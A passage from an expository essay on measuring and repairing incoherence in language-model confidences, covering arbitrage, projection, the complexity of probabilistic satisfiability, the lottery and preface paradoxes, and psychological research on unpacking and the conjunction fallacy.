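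The equality shows whether rounding alone could explain a profit. If a model holds coherent confidences but rounds them to two decimals, no number moves by more than 0.005, so rounding cannot create a profit above 0.005. Many stated confidences are coarser. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 can move each number by up to 0.025, which equals the profit from the two dates. The confidences in both dates could have started at 0.775, with one rounded up and the other down. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 cannot explain the profit of 0.10 from the causes.

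### Projection and its guarantee

Many coherent sets lie within 0.10 of the model's confidences. For instance, C1 and C5 could both be 0.775, or they could be 0.70 and 0.85. Projection usually means choosing the coherent set with the smallest Euclidean distance to the model's confidences, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the port, only one set has the smallest distance, and the proof uses that set.

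*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) notes that, for a partition, projection usually subtracts an equal share of the excess from every confidence. The confidences in the three causes sum to 0.30 too much, so each loses 0.10. If the subtraction would make a confidence negative, that confidence becomes 0 and the others share the rest of the excess equally. For example, confidences of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.05 become 0.775, 0.225 and 0.

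The total squared error of C2 to C4 falls by 0.03 whichever cause is the true one:

| True main cause | Error before projection | Error after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Early silting | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Plague | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Something else | 1.29 | 1.26 |

This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If the three confidences are the coordinates of a point, the three possible outcomes all lie in the plane where the coordinates add up to 1. The shortest line from the model's point to that plane meets the plane at a right angle, at the projected point. The squared distance from the model's point to any outcome therefore equals the squared distance from the projected point to that outcome plus the squared length of the shortest line, which is 3 × 0.10² = 0.03.

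In general the angle is a right angle or wider, so the saving may be larger but never smaller. If p is the model's set of confidences, r its projection and w the truth values in any possible case, then

‖r − w‖² ≤ ‖p − w‖² − ‖p − r‖²,

where the double bars denote Euclidean distance. This happens with the two dates, where the saving is largest if the harbour silted up between them.

A more familiar way to make the confidences in the three causes add up to 1 is to divide each by their sum, 1.30, which gives 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. If early silting was the main cause, this raises the squared error from 0.29 to 0.33, although it lowers the error in the other two cases. The division is still a projection, but for a different distance. Predd and colleagues show that every proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, and that projecting by that measure improves that score in every case. The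 choice of repair should therefore depend on how the confidences will later be scored.

The reduction in squared error depends on the square of the distance from coherence, so repairing a slight incoherence helps very little. Kotawala built 1,876 sets of forecasts by dividing logically related questions at random among four language models. Each model's own forecasts were already coherent, so any conflict came from combining them. Among the sets with known outcomes, projection lowered squared error by an average of 0.054 in the quarter furthest from coherence and made no measurable difference in the half closest to it.

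Kotawala also asked another language model to reconcile the forecasts in 100 partitions. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.214 to 0.028, but the distance grew in seven partitions. Projection removed all the incoherence in about a millisecond per partition. As Kotawala acknowledges, the comparison favours projection because the program received the logical relations as input, whereas the language model had to infer them from the text.

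### What each measure leaves out

A third way to measure incoherence is to take one rule at a time and record how far the confidences break it. The three measures disagree about the port:

| Conflict | Violation of the rule | Arbitrage profit | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes add up to 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.173 |
| Earlier date exceeds later date | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| Both together | two separate numbers | 0.10 | 0.177 |

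Arbitrage profit depends only on the worst conflict. If the model corrected the dates and left the causes alone, the arbitrage profit would still be 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect when they combined questions about two shares without linking them, since the profit for the combined set was the larger of the two separate profits. An answer with one conflict can therefore score the same as one with twenty conflicts of that size. Euclidean distance adds up the squares of all the changes, so the smaller conflicts also affect it, though only slightly in this example.

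The number of claims in a conflict also affects some measures. If the excess of 0.30 were spread over twenty possible causes instead of three, the rule violation would still be 0.30. But the Euclidean distance would fall to 0.067, and the arbitrage profit to 0.015, because the bettor would need twenty tickets to collect the same 30 cents. In a long answer, the total may therefore be badly wrong even when the profit is low.

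According to *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024), a measure of incoherence should be zero for coherent confidences and positive for all others. Many measures qualify, because any reasonable distance to the set of coherent confidences meets this requirement. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the size of the sure loss (the arbitrage profit) is a poor measure of how well confidences guide action, and that proper scoring rules are better. Arbitrage profit is more useful for finding a conflict and proving it exists than for estimating how much harm it will do.

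### Conflicts that appear only in larger groups

Checking one rule at a time is attractive because each check involves only a few claims. An earlier benchmark by Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) works this way, with separate checks for negations, conjunctions and other relations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses three checks: whether a reworded event keeps its probability, whether a broader event has at least the probability of a narrower one, and whether the probabilities of a partition add up to 1. The linear program tests every consequence of the probability laws at once. According to Andrews, no further test of the same data could find incoherence in a set of confidences that passes.

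A puzzle from Finger and De Bona, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, shows that checking probabilities in pairs can miss an incoherence. Three friends have a regular table at a bar, and at least two of them are there every night, so no two are ever absent together. Each claims to go on only 60% of nights, which would mean being absent on 40%. Any two of these claims could be true together, because the two friends' absences would take up 80% of nights, but all three would require absences on 120% of nights. If a ticket on each friend's absence costs 0.40 and pays 1, a bettor who sold a third of each ticket would take in 0.40 and pay out at most 0.33.

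Checking larger groups of claims can still miss a conflict. Suppose an answer offers eleven mutually exclusive explanations and gives each a confidence of 0.10. Any ten of these confidences add up to exactly 1, which is coherent, but all eleven add up to 1.10. The arbitrage profit is only 0.10/11, or about 0.009, so the missed conflict is small by that measure, at least in this example.

Confidences can also be incoherent when different parts of a system produce them. In one of Kotawala's examples, four models each estimated the chance that the largest stock market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no model had that information, and their estimates added up to 2.50 instead of 1. A program that scores each claim of a long answer in a separate call can produce the same kind of incoherence. Kotawala proves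 that coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only if no logical relation between the parts adds a further restriction.

Partial checks are still useful for repair. Dragonevskiy proves that projection lowers the squared error in every possible case, even if it enforces only some of the true relations. The repaired confidences may remain incoherent, but every possible case obeys all the relations, so the geometric argument still applies.

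### How hard a complete check is

The linear program needs a list of possible cases, which can be very long. Forty claims with no logical relations between them have 2⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, about 1.1 trillion. Computer scientists call the general problem of deciding whether any probability distribution fits a set of logical formulas, each with a given probability, probabilistic satisfiability. George Boole posed a version of it in 1854.

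Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check because a coherent set of n confidences never needs more than n + 1 cases with positive weight. The repaired confidences for the port needed four such cases. A method guaranteed to find the answer in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would give such a method for every problem in the large class NP. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

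The problem stays NP-complete even if every logical relation involves at most two claims. The proof uses an NP-complete puzzle in which each point of a network must receive one of three colours and linked points must differ. Each point gets three claims, "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue", each with a confidence of 1/3. The rules are that no point has two colours and that linked points never share one. The three claims about a point exclude each other and their confidences add up to 1, so if the confidences are coherent, every case with positive weight gives each point exactly one colour and therefore solves the puzzle. Conversely, rotating the colours of one solution gives two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three produces the required confidences. The confidences are thus coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof needs the confidences because making every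 claim false would satisfy the rules alone.

The claims in an ordinary answer are rarely connected in such a complicated way. If each of forty claims about dates implies the next, only 41 combinations of true and false are possible. If forty claims fall into eight unrelated groups of five, a program can check each group separately, with at most 32 combinations in each. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for relations that involve at most two claims, if the links between the claims form no loops. Checking only small groups is also manageable, since forty claims contain 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

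Even when the relations are less tidy, a program doesn't have to list all the cases in advance. It can start with a few and use a logic solver to find another that brings the weights closer to the stated confidences, repeating this until the confidences fit or no useful case remains. With this method, Finger and De Bona solved a problem with 50 probabilities and 400 basic statements in 0.76 seconds, and one with 100 probabilities and 200 basic statements in 29.4 seconds. Both came from the easier regions of their random test problems, so harder problems may take longer. Still, these times suggest that a program can easily handle a few dozen claims with simple relations.

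### When the relations are wrong

Projection guarantees an improvement only if the relations it enforces are true. Suppose silting and plague were both main causes of the port's decline, so C2 and C3 are both true. The model's confidences of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 have a squared error of 0.49, and projection raises it to 0.66. The supposed sure gain also disappears, because a bettor who sold one ticket on each cause would take in $1.30 and pay out $2.00.

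In this example, projection lowers the error by 0.03 if exactly one cause is true and raises it by 0.17 if silting and plague are both true. It therefore helps on average only if the chance that both are true is below 15%. A program that extracts relations from text could easily misread a phrase such as "main cause" more than 15% of the time.

Kotawala may have met this problem in practice. Projection lowered the average error for negations, conjunctions and partitions, but for statements of the form "A or B" the error rose slightly, by 0.0027. This rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Kotawala attributes it to a few questions whose recorded outcomes contradicted the assumed relation, for instance where A was recorded as true but "A or B" as false.

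Missing a relation does much less harm than inventing one. If the program misses that C1 implies C5, it leaves the confidences about the dates unchanged but still improves those about the causes. It should therefore enforce only the relations it has good reason to trust, even though some conflicts will remain. Kotawala's method takes the relations as given, which suits software that specifies how its questions are related. A long answer leaves most of its relations unstated, and recovering them reliably from free text remains an open problem.

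## What many confident claims imply together

Suppose a model writes a longer answer about the port, with forty claims, and gives each a confidence of 0.95. A reader who needs only one of the claims has good reason to rely on it, but a reader who needs all forty should expect two errors. The chance that the whole answer is free of errors depends on whether mistakes tend to occur together, which the reader can't tell from the forty confidences.

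### Adding up the uncertainties

A claim held with 0.95 confidence has an uncertainty of 0.05. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) starts from Suppes's theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. True premises would make the conclusion true, so whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. The conclusion's uncertainty therefore cannot exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability cannot exceed the sum, because the sum counts cases with several false premises more than once.

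Taking the claims as premises and "all of them are true" as the conclusion gives the lowest possible probability that the answer is free of errors. The highest comes from the implication rule, which forbids giving a conjunction more confidence than any of its parts (people often do so anyway, an error called the conjunction fallacy). For claims at 0.95, the probability that all are true is:

| Number of claims | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
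|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A lottery shows that the lowest values can occur. If one of twenty tickets wins, "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.95 for each ticket. The probability that ten chosen tickets all lose is 0.50, and the probability that all twenty lose is 0. With forty tickets and two winners, each claim still has a probability of 0.95, and the forty claims cannot all be true. Adams and Levine state the general result that if a conclusion needs every one of its premises, its uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if the sum is larger. At 0.95 per claim, the guaranteed minimum probability that all the claims are true falls to 0 at twenty claims.

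### The preface and the lottery

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a set of beliefs that an author knows cannot all be true, though each seems rational. An author normally believes each statement in a book, but an author whose earlier books needed corrections also has good reason to believe that the new one contains a mistake. Authors often acknowledge such mistakes in a preface, as the mathematician R. L. Wilder did in a 1952 textbook when he thanked colleagues and absolved them of "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

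The philosopher Henry Kyburg had published a related puzzle in 1961. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize, so each ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing. That seems high enough to accept that the ticket will lose. But if accepting two statements requires accepting their conjunction, then accepting that each ticket will lose requires accepting that no ticket will win, although one certainly will.

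Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, argues that each paradox rules out an easy way of dismissing the other. The vagueness of everyday talk about belief can't explain the lottery paradox, because its probabilities are exact. The mathematics of probability can't explain the preface paradox, because it involves no numbers.

Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, treats both puzzles as among the main challenges to the view that believing a claim just means having a confidence in it above some threshold, such as 0.9. Someone who holds this view can accept the author's beliefs as they stand, but must then allow that a person may believe many claims without believing their conjunction.

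Kyburg was content with that result. He gave up the rule that believed claims may always be conjoined, and in 1970 he named the insistence on it "conjunctivitis". Giving up the rule is a considerable loss, since most reasoning combines one belief with another. Makinson therefore proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, with error bounds that people can calculate. One such bound is the sum of the claims' uncertainties. Two claims at 0.95 have a joint probability of at least 0.90, which is often good enough, but the joint probability of twenty such claims may be zero.

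Other philosophers keep the rule and deny that high confidence is enough for belief. The strictest version is that people should believe only what is certain. Kyburg objected in 1963 that this would leave them with almost no beliefs about the world. A milder version makes an exception for lotteries, because the only reason to think a ticket will lose is the odds. But this does not help with the preface, whose author has ordinary evidence for each statement. A practical compromise is to treat every accepted claim as certain, and combine it freely with others, until something forces people to withdraw it. Makinson finds this too coarse when people can grade their beliefs.

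In 1965 Makinson answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set is not. The author would then have to change some belief to become rational, an implication Makinson called "perhaps unwelcome". By 2012 Makinson thought one lesson of the two paradoxes was that beliefs can be rational but inconsistent.

All these responses treat belief as all or nothing. The contradiction disappears when confidence comes in degrees. A model can consistently give each of forty claims a probability of 0.95 and "at least one of these claims is false" a probability of 0.87, because a single probability distribution can produce all forty-one numbers. The model doesn't have to retract anything, but its confidence in the individual claims now limits how confident it can be in a closing summary.

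### What a closing summary may say

A summary that implies the claims it rests on cannot coherently have a higher confidence than any of them. For example, the summary "the harbour silted up before 1380, and this was the main cause of the port's decline" can have a confidence of at most 0.70, because its second half had a confidence of 0.70 in the original answer about the port. If the model states the summary at 0.90, or writes "clearly", its confidence is too high.

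A summary may also follow from its supporting claims without implying them. "The port was in decline by 1400" follows from "silting had put the port into decline by 1390", but the port could also have declined because of plague. The summary may therefore deserve more confidence than the claim about silting. The sum of the supporting claims' uncertainties sets only a minimum confidence for such a summary. A model can state the summary very firmly without being incoherent, although a reader may fairly ask what other evidence supports it.

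Weakening the summary can help a great deal. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" is unsafe, because it depends on every report. "At least 600 are Democrats" can survive some mistakes. If each of n claims has an uncertainty of ε, then the uncertainty of "more than a of them are true" is at most

ε / (1 − a/n),

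or 1 if that is smaller. For forty claims at 0.95, "more than thirty are true" has an uncertainty of at most 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. It is false only if at least ten claims are false. Since the average number of false claims is two, that can happen at most a fifth of the time. With independent errors it would happen only about once in 50,000 times.

The model can therefore assign at least 80% confidence to "most of this is right", even though "all of this is right" might have no chance of being true. Perhaps someone who writes a long book asserts only that the vast majority of its statements are true, in which case a preface that admits to errors does not contradict the book.

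### Claims that stand or fall together

The guaranteed values differ widely from those for independent errors, so the result depends heavily on how the errors are related. Adams and Levine regard independence as an empirical assumption, which logic alone cannot supply. Independence often fails when claims share a source.

Suppose all forty claims come from one chronicle, which has a 96% chance of being genuine. If it is genuine, each claim has a 0.99 probability of being true, independently of the others. If it is a forgery, every claim is false. Each claim still has a confidence of about 0.95, and the expected number of errors is still about two. But the probability that all forty claims are true is 0.64, compared with 0.13 if errors were independent. The probability that more than half are true falls from almost 1 to 0.96, because there is a 4% chance that the chronicle is forged. Sharing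 a source therefore raises both the probability that every claim is true and the probability that every claim is false.

To tell the two cases apart, one can ask how confident the model would be in one claim if another turned out to be false. If errors are independent, its confidence stays at 0.95. In the chronicle case, it drops to about 0.19, because a false claim is strong evidence of forgery.

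Shared errors also weaken corroboration. Suppose either toll records or merchants' letters, if accurate, would establish that trade collapsed, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 that the records are accurate and 0.80 that the letters are. If their errors are independent, the probability that trade collapsed is at least 0.98. Without that assumption, we can conclude only that it is at least 0.90, because the letters might be wrong whenever the records are.

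A larger example, adapted from Adams and Levine, concerns ten unsigned customs ledgers. A model compares all 45 pairs and gives each pair a 0.90 chance of being in the same handwriting. The probability that one clerk wrote all ten could still be only 0.50. This is the case if each ledger has a 0.05 chance of being the only one by a different clerk, and one clerk otherwise wrote them all. Each pair then has a 0.10 chance of including the different ledger, and so a 0.90 chance of matching.

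The result is very different if the comparisons err independently. Adams and Levine start by treating every possible division of the items into groups as equally likely. From there, 45 matching reports leave an uncertainty of about 0.02, even if each comparison is right only two-thirds of the time. Adams and Levine call such inferences "deceptively deductive" because the conclusion follows by logic but the confidence in it comes from assuming independence. Forty-five judgments by one model could easily share an error, for instance if the model attributes a common writing style to one person.

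### Chains in which each step rests on the last

An answer about history often tells a causal story. For example, the harbour silted up, so ships stopped calling, so the merchants left, so the town lost its charter. Each claim implies the one before it, since an event that never happened can't cause anything. To be coherent, the confidences therefore cannot rise along the chain.

The confidences may need to fall quickly from one step to the next. If the model gives the silting 0.90, and gives each later step 0.90 assuming the previous one is true, its confidences in the four claims are 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. This calculation follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not assume independence. If the model writes 0.90 beside all four claims, the reader needs to know whether the later numbers are confidences in the claims themselves or assume the previous step is true.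 If they are confidences in the claims themselves, they are coherent only if each later step is certain once the previous one is true.

Dragonevskiy proves a related result for chains of logical deductions. Suppose each step uses the previous conclusion and at most m other premises, each with an uncertainty of at most ε. Suppose also that the confidence in each conclusion falls below the minimum set by the sum rule by at most δ. After n steps, the uncertainty has grown by at most

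n(mε + δ).

With five steps, one extra premise per step, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the increase is at most 0.30. Dragonevskiy contrasts this bounded increase with what happens when a model writes out its reasoning. An early mistake becomes part of the text the model continues from, and the confidence in the final claim may not reflect it.

Dragonevskiy adds that overstating confidence in the final claim gives a bettor a sure profit. This is true only if the laws of probability set a maximum for that claim, as they do in the story of the port, where the claim about the charter implies the silting and everything in between. If the final claim could be true for some other reason, the formula gives only a minimum, and high confidence may be coherent.

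### Two claims that are each "probably" true

Verbal hedges make these losses harder to see. If "probably" means a probability above 0.5, two independent claims at 0.70 are each probably true, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49. Without assuming independence, we can guarantee that both are probably true together only if their probabilities of being false add up to less than 0.5.

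The July 2026 benchmark by Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on thirteen kinds of inference, including the faulty one from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B". Accuracy across the models was lowest on this inference, at 43%, and highest on the inference from "probably" to "might", at 74%.

The wording also affected how often the models rejected the faulty inference. On questions without negation, they rejected it 52% of the time on average when it concerned two people going to the same event, but 39% when it concerned one person doing two things. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 96% to 56%, while Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it almost every time in both versions.

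Part of this drop may come from reasonably assuming that the events are dependent. In one of the benchmark's examples, the premises are that Savir will probably attend an event and that Savir will probably give a presentation. If the presentation is at the event, giving it requires attending, so "probably both" follows from the second premise alone. The benchmark counts "yes" as an error because the premises do not specify where the presentation takes place.

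Rejecting the faulty inference does not prove that a model understands it, either. GPT-5.4-mini rejected it about 95% of the time. But when told that two people would probably both attend, it accepted only 23% of the time that the first would probably attend, and 66% of the time that the second would. These rejections may partly reflect a general tendency to answer "no", which Hasan and colleagues also measured. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, never accepted the faulty inference or rejected the valid ones. The researchers scored only the first word of each reply and switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so a model that reasons before writing a summary may do better.

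In *Reasoning from uncertain premises*, participants who received hedged premises most often gave the conclusion the same likelihood as the less likely premise, or a lower one, but individuals were not very consistent. The probability that both premises are true can be at most that of the less likely premise, and it reaches that maximum when the more likely premise is true whenever the less likely one is. If two claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.70, the probability that both are true is 0.49, not 0.70.

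## Support theory and the unpacking effect in people

The answer about the port gave "something else was the main cause" a confidence of 0.20. If the claim had been worded "war, a rival port, the loss of the charter or something else", it would have covered the same cases, so its confidence should still be 0.20. But people often give the longer description a higher probability. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, because the longer description unpacks the claim into specific cases. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed the best-known explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). Their theory is about people, and separate experiments are needed to test whether it also fits language models.

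### Support and the rules it follows

According to the theory, people judge the probability of descriptions, not of events. A description A evokes some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The evidence may be data, such as a homicide rate, or an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

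P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Another rule links a broad claim H to the separate cases H₁ and H₂ that make it up. "Homicide", for example, consists of homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger. In the 1994 version, listing the cases never lowers the support for H, and the support for the list equals the sum of the supports for the cases. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed the second part in 1997, so that a list can have less support than its cases have separately. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the revised rule as

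s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

The first inequality is included because a list may remind people of cases they had overlooked or make familiar cases more prominent. This inequality implies that unpacking a claim raises its judged probability or leaves it unchanged, while unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect on the claim.

Suppose the port declined because of silting, plague, war or a rival port, and that these have supports of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Someone who judges silting against "some other cause" will not think of the other three in full. Koehler and colleagues represent this with a weight w between 0 and 1, which multiplies the combined support of the unlisted causes. If w is 0.5 throughout, the judgments are:

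| Cause | Support | Judged against "some other cause" | Judged against the other three by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silting | 4 | 4/(4 + 3) = 0.571 | 0.40 |
| Plague | 3 | 3/(3 + 3.5) = 0.462 | 0.30 |
| War | 2 | 2/(2 + 4) = 0.333 | 0.20 |
| A rival port | 1 | 1/(1 + 4.5) = 0.182 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.548 | 1.00 |

The last column uses the 1994 rule, under which listed causes count in full. If people gave listed causes somewhat less than full weight, the total would fall between 1 and 1.548.

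The theory also predicts that the judged probabilities of two complementary claims sum to 1, however much people neglect the unlisted causes. In the example, "some other cause, rather than silting" has a judged probability of 3/(3 + 4) = 0.429, and silting has 0.571. Asking about a claim and its negation would therefore reveal no incoherence, even though the same person's four separate judgments are far from coherent.

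Koehler and colleagues suggest that people neglect the alternatives more when the claim they are judging has strong support, and propose w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant. If the four causes have equal support s, their probabilities add up to 4/(1 + 3w). With b = 0.1, this total is 1.08 when s is 1 and 1.43 when s is 4. Evidence that fits all four causes should therefore raise all four probabilities, even though under the laws of probability one can rise only if another falls.

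To test this, the researchers told 115 Stanford students and staff one course that a fictional student had taken and asked them to judge the probability of the student's major, which had to be economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Each participant judged all four majors for each of four courses. The researchers mixed up the questions and changed the students' names so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to make the probabilities add up to 1. Only 7 of the 115 gave totals of 1 or less. The totals were higher for statistics and Western civilization than for French literature and modern physics. The researchers had predicted this because another group had rated the first two courses as more closely related to every one of the majors.

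### Car faults, causes of death and diagnoses

Some of the evidence is older than support theory. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants attributed 8% of failures to the seventh branch on average. Other participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those three branches and "all other problems" had together received 47% in the full tree, so "all other problems" should have received about 47% in the shorter one. It received 14%, and participants attributed most of the difference to the faults that were still listed.

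Judgments about causes of death show the same neglect. In an experiment that Tversky and Koehler describe, participants estimated a 58% probability that a death in the United States was from a natural cause. Other participants judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart attack, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

Experts show the effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a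 total of 69%. Gastroenteritis received 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

The researchers had told all these doctors that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%. A doctor who followed the instruction gave a coherent list, whichever version they saw. You can see the conflict only by comparing the two versions, so you could not find it by checking the confidences in one answer.

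In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four prognoses, and the averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These sum to 164% rather than 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%. The physicians are unlikely to have forgotten the other outcomes, because it is obvious that a patient who does not survive ten years dies sooner. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to the question drawing attention to one stretch of time.

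Two results suggest that the physicians weren't simply taking the question as a hint that the prognosis was likely. If such hints raised the estimates, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should also sum to more than 100% when different people judge them. But when 149 medical students in Toronto read the same case, the averages summed to 99%. Half the students judged the chance that the man would survive his stay, with an average of 78%, and half judged the chance that he would die during it, with an average of 21%. Tversky and Koehler removed the hint by asking each participant for the percentage of married couples whose number of children equalled the last digit of the participant's telephone number. The percentages for the different digits still summed to more than 100%.

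Unpacking can also change decisions. Another 148 Toronto students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

### The conjunction fallacy

Support theory allows a narrow description to have more support than a broad one, so it can accommodate the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe Linda as 31, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five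 percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to see the mistake once both statements were in front of them, and they tried "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to make this happen. Some readers might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so a new group rated the likelihood of each statement from 1 to 9, where that reading makes less sense. Still, 82% rated the conjunction higher. Another group read the argument from logic and the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing. Asking people which statement they would bet on lowered the error rate to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. One participant, after accepting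 the rule, explained that they had thought the question only asked for their opinion.

Doctors did no better in their own field. When asked about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, they tended to rank partial paralysis, a very atypical symptom, as less likely than partial paralysis together with shortness of breath. Across five such problems, they made this error 91% of the time on average. Of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

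Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging probability by resemblance, since adding "feminist" makes the description more like Linda. One of their comparisons also shows an unpacking effect. Separate groups rated the statements that Linda is a bank teller (3.3 on average), that she is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" (3.9), and that she is a bank teller and a feminist (4.5). The first two statements describe the same event, so mentioning feminism was enough to raise the average rating by 0.6. Ease of recall can cause the same error. When people estimated how many seven-letter words of a given kind would appear in four pages of a novel, the median was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" are easier to recall.

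### When more detail lowers the judgment

Support theory implies that unpacking a claim should not make it seem less probable, and several experiments contradict this. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested 162 students in Britain and the United States. One question described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old girl who loves her stuffed animals. Some participants judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three claims cover the same possibilities, and each question stated the alternative, that Sarah loves all pets.

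Across all the questions, the plain description received an average of 56.2%. Naming a typical example, such as tarantulas, gave 57.3%, which is practically the same. Naming an untypical one, such as horses, gave only 44.6%. Two other groups memorized a list of words that included the example before judging the plain description, and they averaged 55.1% and 55.0%. An untypical example therefore lowered the judgment only when it was part of the claim, not when people merely had it in mind.

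In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern. Listing typical examples had no effect, and listing untypical ones lowered the judged probability. They suggest that people interpret categories narrowly. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of the typical deadly ones, and someone who reads "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" thinks mostly of the three listed. The listed cases then replace stronger ones, whereas support theory expects them to be added to those already in mind. By the same reasoning, an untypical example with unusually strong support should raise the judgment, and they found that as well.

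Judged probability also depends on how diverse the listed examples are. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked some participants for the probability that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. Others read a more diverse list, "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Over four experiments with 1,115 participants, the more diverse lists received higher probabilities overall. In the first experiment, the average for descriptions without examples lay between the averages for the more and less diverse lists.

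*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially if the details already came easily to mind. Redden and Frederick suggest that a longer description is harder to take in, and that people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. This would counteract any increase in how likely the event seems from being reminded of more cases.

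These reversals concern a single judgment of a single claim, described in two ways. Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted a rise in three such comparisons but found it in only two. In one of those two, people thought "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more probable than "the trial will not result in a guilty verdict", perhaps because many had forgotten about hung juries. Adding up separate judgments of each part produces an excess much more dependably. In the port example, naming war and a rival port might well raise the confidence in "something else", while naming an earthquake and a fire might lower it. But separate judgments of a dozen possible causes would very probably sum to more than 1.

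The prediction about complements has exceptions too. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found in 1999 that two complementary claims can sum to less than 1 when both have little support. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums on both sides of 1. They take this as evidence that people treat the claim they are asked about differently from its alternative, whereas the ratio formula treats the two symmetrically. In other experiments, the sums of 1 may come partly from asking people for a number. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* argues that a scale from 0 to 100 invites people to divide it between the two claims, which draws their attention to an alternative they might otherwise ignore.

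### Noise in place of neglect

A rival explanation is that people follow the laws of probability but make random errors when they consult their memory. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) models memory as many episodes, each marked 1 if event A happened in it and 0 if it did not. To judge the probability of A, a person counts the ones and divides by the number of episodes. The person misreads each mark with a small probability d, reading a 1 as a 0 or a 0 as a 1.

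If the true proportion of ones is P, the person correctly reads a share 1 − d of these and wrongly adds a share d of the zeros. The average judgment is therefore

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

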